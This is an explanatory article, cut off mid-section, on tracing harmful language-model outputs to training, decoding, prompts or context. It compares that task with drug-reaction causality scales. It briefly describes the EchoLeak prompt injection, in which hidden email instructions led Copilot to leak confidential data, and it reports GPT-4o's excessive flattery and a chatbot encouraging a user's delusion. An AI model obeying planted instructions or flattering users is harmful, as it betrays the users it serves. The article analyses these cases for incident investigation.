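# Attributing a Harmful AI Output to Training, Decoding, Prompting or Context

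## What it means for training, decoding, a prompt or context to cause an output

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large collection of writing. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and AI agents, which use software tools to run commands, send messages or spend money. Some of their output is harmful, such as wrong advice about a medicine, encouragement of a delusion, or a command that wipes a company's database. Attribution means finding out which part of the system produced the harmful output. This matters mainly because the repairs differ. An operator can delete a bad line from a chatbot's instructions in a minute, but a flaw in the training may require retraining the model.

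The candidate causes are pretraining, fine-tuning, decoding settings, the system prompt, the user's message and any other context the model received. All six contribute to a single answer.

### From training to text

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot, a customer asks whether two painkillers are safe together, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. The history of that answer starts with the training of the chatbot's neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Fine-tuning, which the Safety Report calls "post-training", covers all later training that changes the weights. Developers may train the model further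 on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The weights are fixed by the time the customer types a question.

The customer, though, deals with a system that includes more than the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Part of that software, the scaffolding, assembles the model's input. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that scaffolding may use a template to join the system prompt, the user's message and material from tools. The system prompt holds the pharmacy's standing instructions, such as to be brief and reassuring. Other context is anything else in the input, such as a retrieved leaflet, a tool's output, stored memory or earlier turns of the conversation. The model receives all of this as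 one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

What happens next is a loop, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write out as a causal model. In slightly simplified notation, step *i* has two parts:

$$d_i = f(s_{i-1}), \qquad t_i = g(d_i, u_i)$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ is the sequence so far, input and partial answer together. The function $f$ is the network with its weights, and $d_i$ is the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. The function $g$ is the sampler, which picks one token $t_i$ using random noise $u_i$. The system appends that token to the sequence and repeats the loop until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

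Decoding settings act on the second part. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature near zero concentrates them on the most likely token. Top-k sampling restricts the choice to the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling restricts it to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold *p*. Because every chosen token goes back into the input, an early random choice can affect the rest of the output. If the sampler happens to pick "Yes" as the opening word about the painkillers, the network computes everything after it from an input that includes that "Yes".

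### Caused, compared with what?

The customer's wrong answer depended on the model's training, the prompt, the leaflet in its context and the random draw during decoding. Changing any one of these might have changed the answer, so we can't say which one caused it until we specify what alternative we are comparing against.

Lawyers and statisticians have long faced the same problem. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit by women who blamed the cholesterol drug Lipitor for their diabetes. Its example patient, Juanita, took 80 mg a day for three years. We could ask whether she fell ill because she took 80 mg rather than 40, or because she took it for three years rather than two. Each question compares what happened with a different hypothetical, so the answers may differ.

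For an AI system, an engineer can build the imaginary world. It is the reference configuration, the version of the system with which the incident is compared. If the pharmacy's chatbot gave the right answer under last week's system prompt, the prompt edit is the cause relative to last week. If a competitor's model gives the right answer even under the new prompt, the cause relative to that model lies in the training. These statements can both be true of the same answer. Which comparison to run depends on who is asking, because people can change different parts of the system. The pharmacy, for example, can change its prompt but cannot retrain the model.

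With the comparison fixed, a cause becomes something to count. The harm rate is the share of repeated runs of one configuration that produce the harmful output. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, who rebuild reported agent failures in order to test the reported cause, define the effect of a cause as a difference between two probabilities. For a candidate cause *C* and a harmful output *h*:

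$$\tau = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(C)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg C)]$$

The "do" means the experimenter sets the candidate instead of finding it already there. Everything else stays the same, and the two harm rates estimate the two probabilities. Some candidates cannot be removed, because a model must have some weights and some temperature. For those, "without *C*" means using another value, such as the previous version of the weights.

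*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior (2026)* gives a small example in which a LLaMA model received one unfinished sentence about "Hillary" 100 times and produced a toxic continuation 19 times. With the word "suspect" masked, the count fell to 0 in 100, so the estimate of τ for that word is 19 percentage points. Masking only "Hillary" or only "just" also brought the count to 0. Differences in harm rate therefore can't be read as shares of a total, because joint causes can each account for the whole harm.

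Three research communities that mostly work separately use the same idea of removal: each perturbs or removes something and observes the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) describes one community that attributes outputs to parts of the input, another that attributes them to training examples, and a third that attributes them to components inside the network, such as single neurons. Training set a neuron's weights and the input activated it, so finding the neuron shows how those causes produced the output and does not identify an alternative to them.

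### One output, a rate, and a change in the rate

"Why did the chatbot say this?" can be about one occasion, a tendency, or a date, and each calls for different evidence.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives the dangerous answer in 3% of runs under the old system prompt and 4% under the new one. The edit raised the harm rate by one percentage point, but whether it caused the answer this customer got is a separate question.

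*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) treats a language model as a family of probability distributions, with each choice of decoding settings in effect a different model. Finding out what would have happened under another input then means running the model on that input, many times if necessary. What actually happened has no bearing on the result. An advantage of this method is that it needs only ordinary access to the model. For rare harms, though, the probability that a change would have prevented the harm mostly reflects how rare the harm was. Under the old prompt, the customer would have avoided the bad answer with probability 97%, which makes the edit look decisive, but a stray comma that left the harm rate at 4% would also have "prevented" the answer with probability 96%.

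Chatzi and colleagues instead hold the sampler's noise fixed and ask what the model would have produced from a changed input. They imagine a model with two tokens, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, whose sampler picks A. A change to the input then moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. Under their sampling rule, the output would certainly still have been A, because the change made A more likely. Under Beckers's rule, it would have been A with probability 0.7. Both rules are consistent with everything observable about the model's probabilities, and Chatzi and colleagues accept that the single case is undetermined unless one models how the sampler works. They store the state of the random number generator to reuse the noise, while *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models (2024)* infers the noise from the output text. Both methods require access to the sampler, and Beckers points out that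 users of the popular commercial models do not have it.

Harm rates alone still narrow the range. If RR is the harm rate with the candidate divided by the harm rate without it, Dawid and Musio show that the probability that the candidate caused a particular case is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

provided the rates apply to that case and the candidate's presence is not itself a sign of how the case would have turned out. For the pharmacy, RR is 4/3, so the probability that the edit produced this customer's answer lies somewhere between 25% and 100%, which is hardly a verdict. When a candidate raises the harm rate from 1% to 19%, the lower bound is about 95%, and the distinction between the tendency and the occasion hardly matters any more.

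Questions about a tendency avoid this difficulty. In a harmless example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. This ratio is not τ, because it comes from observed shares and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask it different things. In training, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The prompt therefore helps explain why mentions were concentrated in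 Nerdy responses, and the fine-tuning reward better explains why they increased overall, but neither finding explains why any particular reply mentioned a goblin.

When the question is why an output became more common on a particular date, the natural reference configuration is the system as it was the day before. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Pretraining may well have made flattery possible, but it was the same before and after the release, so it cannot by itself explain the jump, which leaves the update. OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Ezell and colleagues quote, that changes in the update that had each looked beneficial may have tipped the balance when combined. The following month xAI's Grok chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a modification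 of the system prompt. Even when no one has changed the system, the rate of an output can still change because users have started asking for different things.

### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of agent incidents into three groups. *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next, and consist of training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use, and include an unclear task, a tool that fails and a web page with malicious text. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook part of the existing code (an error of observation) or miss that subscriptions require repeated billing (an error of understanding).

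Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter the malicious input or the harmful output. The contextual factor was the email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error was that the agent either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public information is not enough to tell which error occurred, and they list the records that would help.

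Most of the candidate causes fit into the system and contextual factors. Decoding settings have no category of their own, although temperature and random seeds appear among the details to keep for reconstructing an incident. The formula for τ can't isolate the effect of a cognitive error, because nobody can remove a misunderstanding while leaving the weights, input and sampler unchanged. Ezell and colleagues more or less accept this. They treat cognitive errors as the step closest to the incident, arising from the system and the context, and as a source of hypotheses that doesn't imply a human-like mind.

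They also admit that system and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. The system prompt seems just as hard to classify, because it is the same for every user but reaches the model as text, in the same sequence as the user's message. They advise putting a factor in whichever category best points to a repair. That is sensible for an engineer, but two careful investigators could still classify the same cause differently.

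### The cause of the output and the cause of the injury

What caused a harmful output and whether that output injured someone are separate causal questions that need separate evidence. A psychiatric case shows how easily the two are confused. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who began using GPT-4o when she was badly short of sleep after a spell on call. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Over another sleepless night she pressed it to "unlock" information about him and to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also described "digital resurrection tools" as emerging and assured her that she was not crazy. Several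 hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital with the delusion that she could communicate with him. She recovered and went home after seven days, but the delusion returned three months later.

The timing suggests a link between the chatbot and the illness. Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea about her brother arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use, with no precursor. The case also fits the pattern that drug-safety assessors look for: onset after exposure, recovery after exposure stops and relapse when it resumes. But several other things also came and went over the same period.

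| | Before first admission | During recovery | Before second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Immersive use, GPT-4o | Interrupted; resumed after discharge | Extensive use, GPT-5 |
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then a sleepless night | Sleep medication as needed | Limited sleep during air travel |
| Methylphenidate (a stimulant) | Taken daily | Withheld | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | Taken daily | Tapered | Restarted |
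| Antipsychotic | None | Given | Stopped |

Every row changes in step with her symptoms, so we can't tell from her recovery or relapse whether the chatbot was the cause. The relapse is some evidence against the chatbot being the cause, since Pierre and colleagues judge that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. They conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot played a facilitating or mediating role in the first episode. In López González's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the four psychiatrists, says heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, may trigger it, or may worsen an illness to which the person was already prone. Because of this uncertainty, the group uses the term "AI-associated" psychosis.

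None of this helps explain why ChatGPT produced the encouraging replies. Fine-tuning may have made the model too agreeable, which is roughly what Pierre and colleagues suspect of chatbots in general. Her request for magical realism or the length of the conversation may have led to the replies, or the sampler may have picked an unusual continuation. The case report describes no attempt to distinguish these possibilities. To do that, an investigator would load the logged conversation into the same version of GPT-4o, generate the next reply many times with and without the magical-realism request, and compare how often the replies were encouraging. The difference would be τ for that part of her message, but it would not help establish what caused her psychosis.

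## How drug-safety assessors decide whether a drug caused a reaction

Drug-safety assessors deal every day with cases like that of the woman whose delusions came and went along with her chatbot use, her sleep and her medicines. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the cause may be the drug, the disease it was meant to treat, another medicine or an ordinary virus. A clinical trial could compare thousands of people with and without the drug, but the assessor has one patient and one event, often known only from a short report by a doctor, a drug company or the patient.

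It is hard to determine whether a drug caused a reaction, according to guidance from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden (WHO-UMC). Few reactions are specific to one drug, there is usually no diagnostic test, and giving the drug again is rarely ethical. Most cases therefore fall between "certain" and "unlikely".

Two observations are especially useful. In a dechallenge, the patient stops taking the drug and the doctor checks whether the reaction subsides. In a rechallenge, the patient takes it again and the doctor checks whether the reaction returns. Recovery after a dechallenge is fairly weak evidence by itself, because many illnesses clear up without any change in treatment. A return on rechallenge is stronger evidence, because an unrelated illness would have to recur just as the patient restarted the drug. But doctors would not restart a drug that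 had nearly killed the patient, and sometimes even a dechallenge is impossible, because the patient has died, the damage is permanent or the drug was a single dose of vaccine. An engineer can rerun a chatbot's recorded conversation a hundred times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient's treatment.

A 2008 review found 34 methods for turning such evidence into a verdict, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017). Some rely on expert judgment under fixed categories. Others are algorithms, which may be scored questionnaires or flowcharts. A third group is Bayesian. The assessor starts with the odds that the drug, rather than something else, causes this kind of event in this kind of patient, then multiplies those odds by a factor for each detail of the case. The factor is how many times more probable the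 detail would be if the drug were responsible than if it were not. This approach is the most principled in theory, but it needs figures that assessors often don't have.

### Expert judgment under fixed categories

In the WHO-UMC system, an expert reads the whole case and picks one of six categories. Four of them form a ladder.

| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug | Further conditions |
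|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response | A specific disorder or recognised drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Disease and other drugs are unlikely causes | Clinically reasonable response | No rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
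| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Disease or other drugs are plausible causes | Not specified | None |

"Plausible" timing means that the interval gives a positive reason to suspect the drug, while "reasonable" timing only means that the interval is not unreasonable. Under the very strict extra condition for "certain", the event must be a specific disorder or a recognised drug effect. Anaphylaxis straight after a drug that the patient has had before meets this condition. An event that does not meet it can never count as certain, even if it comes back on rechallenge.

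The other two categories describe the state of the information in the report. A case is "conditional" when the assessor needs more data and is seeking or already examining them. It is "unassessable" when the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement or check it. These categories let assessors distinguish cases where the drug probably didn't cause the reaction from cases with too little information to judge.

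In practice, the assessor starts from "possible" or "probable", the two most common verdicts, checks whether the criteria fit, and moves up or down a category if they don't. Assessors give limited weight to previous knowledge of the drug because the system exists partly to catch reactions that nobody has seen before.

All this leaves much to the expert's judgment. Mouton and colleagues note that the guidance is deliberately non-explicit and quote an earlier critic who called this style of judgment "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable".

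### The Naranjo questionnaire

One response to that complaint was to break the judgment into small questions and add up the scores for the answers. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, proposed ten questions, each answered yes, no or "do not know". Totals can run from −4 to 13. A drug with a total of 9 or more counts as a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

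Suppose a 58-year-old woman starts taking enalapril, a drug for high blood pressure, and develops a dry cough three weeks later. She had a cold the week before the cough began. Her doctor hears and records the cough, then switches her to a different type of drug, and the cough is gone within two weeks. She had never taken enalapril or a drug of the same type before, and her dose never changed. An answer of "Do not know" scores 0 on every question.

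| Question | Yes | No | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, the package insert lists cough | +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Do not know; she never restarted it | 0 |
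| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Yes, the cold | −1 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Do not know; she never took one | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in blood or other fluids at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 | Do not know; nobody tested | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Do not know; the dose never changed | 0 |
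| 9. Did the patient react similarly to the same or similar drugs in the past? | +1 | 0 | No, this was her first exposure | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, the doctor heard the cough | +1 |
| **Total** | | | | **4** |

So enalapril is a "possible" cause, one point short of "probable". The grade depends on the answer to question 5. If her doctor had established that the cold could not explain the cough, that answer would score +2, and the total of 7 would make the drug a probable cause. If the doctor had never looked into other causes, the answer would be "do not know", and the total of 5 would also make the drug a probable cause. Finding out about the cold rightly lowers the grade, but the scoring also means that a doctor who overlooks the cold will give the drug a higher grade than one who finds it.

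If she took enalapril again (a rechallenge) and the cough returned, the total would rise to 6 if the cold had not been ruled out as a cause, or to 9, which counts as definite, if it had. A strict assessor using the WHO-UMC categories might still choose "probable", because a dry cough is not a specific disorder.

NIDDK's *LiverTox* (2012), a reference work on drug-induced liver injury from a US government health institute, specifies what each answer requires. A "yes" to question 1 requires at least two detailed published reports or a listing in a reliable source. On question 3, recovery scores no points if it resulted from a general treatment or from treatment of the underlying disease. A "no" to question 5 requires a systematic search for other causes, and a risk factor alone does not count as a cause. The assessor may answer "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge if the link is already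 well known and restarting the drug would be unsafe or unethical. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether this exception applies, and a "yes" is worth two points.

When a patient has taken several drugs, the assessor scores each one separately and treats the drug with the highest score as the cause. The assessor also considers whether the drugs interacted, but the scale cannot represent a reaction that two drugs caused only in combination.

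### The Liverpool flowchart

Thirty years later, a research team in Liverpool used the questionnaire on children admitted to hospital with suspected drug reactions, and found it frustrating. Many questions did not apply. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, describe children who repeatedly developed fever with low white-cell counts during chemotherapy. Every assessor thought the drugs were the definite cause, but the scores fell short of the 9 required for a "definite" rating.

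They replaced the points with a flowchart, in which each answer determines the next question. They dropped the placebo question because doctors rarely give placebos outside trials. They thought the wording of question 5 made it hard to answer "no", so they changed it to an estimate of how likely another cause was, with "unsure" as an option. They also let an earlier reaction to the same drug count as much as a positive rechallenge. This matters for chemotherapy, where each new course is in effect a rechallenge.

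The flowchart took several attempts to design. In the first version, 85% of assessments came out as "definite", because some routes led to that rating without a rechallenge or an earlier reaction. A second version lowered that share, but its designers then agreed with one another much less. In the final version, "definite" requires either a positive rechallenge or an earlier reaction to the same drug. The woman with the cough had neither, so her case could not be rated "definite".

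### How well assessors agree

Researchers mostly judge these methods by whether different assessors reach the same verdict. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who call almost everything "possible" will agree most of the time without thinking. Kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

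Suppose two assessors each call 90% of cases possible and 10% probable. By chance alone they would agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compares ten methods and follows a common convention that treats a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 as fair agreement, 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial.

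The table gives kappa for the main methods. The figures for Naranjo and colleagues are ranges across pairs of assessors, and the others are overall values.

| Study | Assessors | Cases | Judgment under categories | Naranjo | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 2 physicians, 4 pharmacists | 63 published cases | 0.21–0.37 | 0.69–0.86 | – |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 7 designers of the flowchart | 40 hospital cases | – | 0.45 | 0.48 |
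| Gallagher and colleagues, new set | The same 7 | 40 hospital cases | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 2 clinicians, 2 pharmacists | 48 drug–event pairs | 0.61 | – | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 1 pharmacist, 3 students | 44 hospital cases | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The 1981 result may overstate how much the questionnaire improves agreement. Six assessors first graded the cases using ordinary definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Six weeks later they graded the same cases in a new random order with the ten questions, and agreement between pairs of assessors rose from 41–57% to 83–92%. Agreement stayed high when they repeated the questionnaire months later. But everyone used the questionnaire second, so practice may have helped. The cases also came from five leading medical journals, and published cases tend to be more complete than routine ones. In Gallagher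 and colleagues' raw hospital cases, kappa for the same questionnaire was about 0.45. Mouton and colleagues also cite two studies in which the questionnaire produced no better agreement than expert judgment using categories.

The Liverpool team's flowchart did about as well as the questionnaire on the first 40 cases, which the team had also used to design it. It did clearly better on 40 new cases. The team could not fully explain the improvement but suspected that growing familiarity played a part. The flowchart also spread the verdicts out more. In the first set, 125 of 280 individual assessments were "definite" with the flowchart, compared with 8 with the questionnaire. This wider spread meant that pairs of assessors more often differed by two steps, with one choosing "definite" and the other "possible".

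Mouton and colleagues then tested the flowchart on people who had not built it. Four assessors in Cape Town judged 48 drug-event pairs drawn from adult hospital admissions. For each pair, two randomly chosen assessors used the flowchart and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories, so nobody graded the same case twice. The two assessors using the categories agreed in 34 of the 48 cases, and the two using the flowchart agreed in 22. This is the cleanest of the four designs, but it is small and somewhat favours the categories, because all four assessors already knew that style of judgment and had only ten practice cases for the flowchart.

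Varallo and colleagues found lower agreement with all ten methods they compared. The highest value was 0.36, for both the WHO-UMC categories and a simple algorithm from 1984. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.10 to 0.53 for the categories and 0.08 to 0.39 for Naranjo), so the ranking is weak evidence that one method beats another. The low agreement across methods is better evidence that a structured form does not by itself make people agree.

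Much of the disagreement is about whether something other than the drug could have caused the reaction. In 1981 this question divided the assessors most, and pharmacists were more inclined than physicians to answer "do not know". In Cape Town, the odds that a clinician would rate the underlying disease as an unlikely cause were about five times the odds for a pharmacist. Assessors there were also asked whether objective evidence supported the suspected mechanism. They answered yes nine times, and seven of those answers came from the same pharmacist. Assessors can look up when a patient took a tablet, but to judge whether something else could explain the illness, they need to know what else causes such illnesses, and this knowledge varies from person to person.

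This may be why narrower methods can do better. In a Spanish study that NIDDK summarises, two reviewers graded 225 cases of suspected liver injury. They agreed on 45% of cases with the Naranjo questionnaire (kappa 0.17) and on 72% with RUCAM, a scale made for liver injury (kappa 0.71). NIDDK criticises the Naranjo questionnaire for lacking criteria specific to liver injury, such as a specific time to onset, the time of recovery and a list of diagnoses to exclude. An assessor using a general questionnaire has to supply these from memory.

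### Language models as assessors

The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million reports of suspected reactions in 2025, far more than experts can grade by hand. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to grade them.

Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (October 2026) presented a system of four AI agents in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. One agent searched the medical literature, another checked the drug's label, a third classified the event as an observable sign or a symptom that only the patient can report, and the last wrote up the causal reasoning. The researchers tested the system on 215 reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs. Its final Naranjo category matched the experts' for 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587.

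That is about as good as human assessors manage, but it is less impressive than it looks. A junior assessor, not the agents, assigned the points after reading the agents' output. The reference scores also started with a junior assessor, before a senior expert reviewed them. The reports also contained little information. On questions 4 and 6 to 9, which include rechallenge, dose and past reactions, every combination scored zero in both sets of scores, so the perfect agreement there is uninformative. The experts graded only ten combinations as probable and none as definite, and a single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 combinations. Kappa was 0.269 on alternative causes, which human assessors also find hard to judge.

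Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had GPT-5.2 assign the points itself. They reported that its final category matched the experts' for 45% of 723 reports. One reason for the disagreement was question 2, on timing. The experts scored it 0 in 99% of cases because the reports gave no treatment dates, while the model often awarded two points by inferring the order of events from the story. This breaks the scoring rule, which requires definite evidence, although the inference is reasonable because people usually report side effects only after taking a drug.

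Heckmann and colleagues also raised agreement to 72% on 100 of the reports by searching for a suitable temperature for each one. No temperature worked better overall, and the search used the experts' answers as its target, so it could not be done for reports that experts had not already graded. The 45% figure is therefore the better guide to how the model would perform on new reports.

Models seem to do better with the WHO-UMC categories. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on 337 drug-level assessments. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 depending on the model and the prompt. The best-scoring setup matched the experts on about nine in ten of the drugs they had called certain or unlikely causes, but on only 28%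 of those they had called possible, the category where assessors most need help.

Identifying the main suspect drug is easier than grading how likely it is that a drug caused the reaction. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models choose the main suspect in reports that listed between two and eleven drugs. The models' choice was among the experts' suspects in 87% to 92% of the 45 reports that could be scored, compared with 87% for pharmacy students and 78% for the suspect named in the original report. But in 28 of those 45 reports, the experts had accepted more than one drug as correct.

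Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the figures may understate how well a current model would do. The human judgments used as the standard also vary between experts. Ha and colleagues' three experts reached a kappa of 0.76, but only after two practice rounds and a discussion of how to read the criteria. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which five senior experts independently judged 31 drug–event combinations and reached a kappa of only 0.05.

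### Missing answers, arbitrary weights and no answer key

Some of the trouble comes from the scoring itself. On six of the ten Naranjo questions, "no" and "do not know" both earn 0, so a low total can mean either that someone investigated thoroughly and found little or that nobody investigated. Consider a patient who takes a drug for the first time at a constant dose, with no rechallenge, placebo or blood test. Even if every other answer points to the drug, the total cannot exceed 7, which is too low for a "definite" rating. Gallagher and colleagues made this objection after seeing how many "unknown" answers their cases produced. Missing information usually lowers the total, but the cough example shows that it can also raise it by hiding evidence that the drug was not the cause, because an unknown answer on question 5 scores higher than a known alternative cause.

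Gallagher and colleagues point out that neither the 1981 paper nor any later work justified the points for each answer or the boundaries between grades. An event that follows the drug earns two points, the same as one that returns on rechallenge. Yet almost every reported reaction follows the drug, whether or not the drug caused it, so this timing barely helps to distinguish drugs that caused the reaction from drugs that didn't. A Bayesian would give it a much smaller weight. Gallagher and colleagues add that weights that work in one setting may fail in another, which is partly why they prefer a flowchart.

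A flowchart also gives some questions more weight than others, because a question that the assessor never reaches cannot affect the result. In Cape Town, only about half of the assessments that got past the first question reached the questions on rechallenge and earlier reactions. If an assessor was unsure whether the underlying disease had caused the event, the flowchart skipped the rechallenge question, even if the reaction had returned when the patient restarted the drug. All four assessors reported that the flowchart had pushed them towards "probable" in cases they felt were definite. In three cases, including one of low blood sugar after insulin, both assessors using the categories chose "definite" and both using the flowchart ended at "probable".

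Most doctors would side with "definite" in the insulin case, but no independent test exists that could settle it, and the same is true of nearly every case in these studies. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their assessors might agree with one another and that "they could also all be wrong". They checked the questionnaire against the consensus of three experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and against another algorithm of the same period. These checks show that the questionnaire reproduces expert opinion, but they can't show that the opinion is correct.

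High agreement therefore does not show that assessors are right, since they would agree perfectly if they called every case "possible". Mouton and colleagues go further and describe a causality grade as an expression of the assessor's uncertainty, not a property of the reaction. They also cite the view that disagreement is useful information, which a standard form can suppress. The same limit applies to the language models' scores, since each study measured them against expert verdicts. In Ha and colleagues' test, a model would have lost a mark for correctly clearing a drug that the experts had wrongly blamed.

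## Testing chance and decoding settings

To find out whether a harmful output was a fluke, an investigator first replays the recorded configuration, usually many times, and counts how often the harm recurs. If the pharmacy's chatbot wrongly approves the two painkillers in 60 of 100 replays, the original error was not just bad luck. If it does so in none, the error may have been bad luck, or the replay may differ from the original run in some way that matters.

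A faithful replay keeps five things the same:

- the model's weights
- the full assembled input, including the system prompt, the retrieved leaflet and any earlier turns
- the decoding settings
- the seed, a number from which the computer generates its random draws
- the serving software, meaning the programs that run the model, along with their hardware

People outside the company can rarely manage all five, partly because companies retire old weights. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists dozens of models with shutdown dates, including 11 December 2026 for GPT-5. The same page marks the seed setting as deprecated and warns that "determinism is not guaranteed" even with the same seed.

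### Why identical requests can get different answers

At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The same input often still produces different text on different runs, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this mainly to changes in how busy the server is.

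Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracts the huge number, the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts the huge number from itself first and then adds 0.1, the 0.1 survives. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order for its sums depends on the batch size. The same question can therefore get slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is more likely, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

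Thinking Machines asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With modified software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, up from 26.

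Small models can also give different outputs when the same prompt is repeated with greedy decoding. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran each prompt five times this way. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. An investigator should therefore count outputs that are harmful in the same way, rather than outputs that match word for word.

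A person or model must then judge which outputs are harmful, and these judgments add noise. Larsen used another language model as the judge. Qwen's five answers were identical on 154 prompts, and on 9 of those the judge gave the identical answers different labels. For Llama this happened on 1 prompt of 643. Having the judge label some of the texts twice measures this noise with little extra work.

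### What temperature and top-p do to an unlikely token

The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If $z_i$ is the logit of token *i* and $T$ is the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

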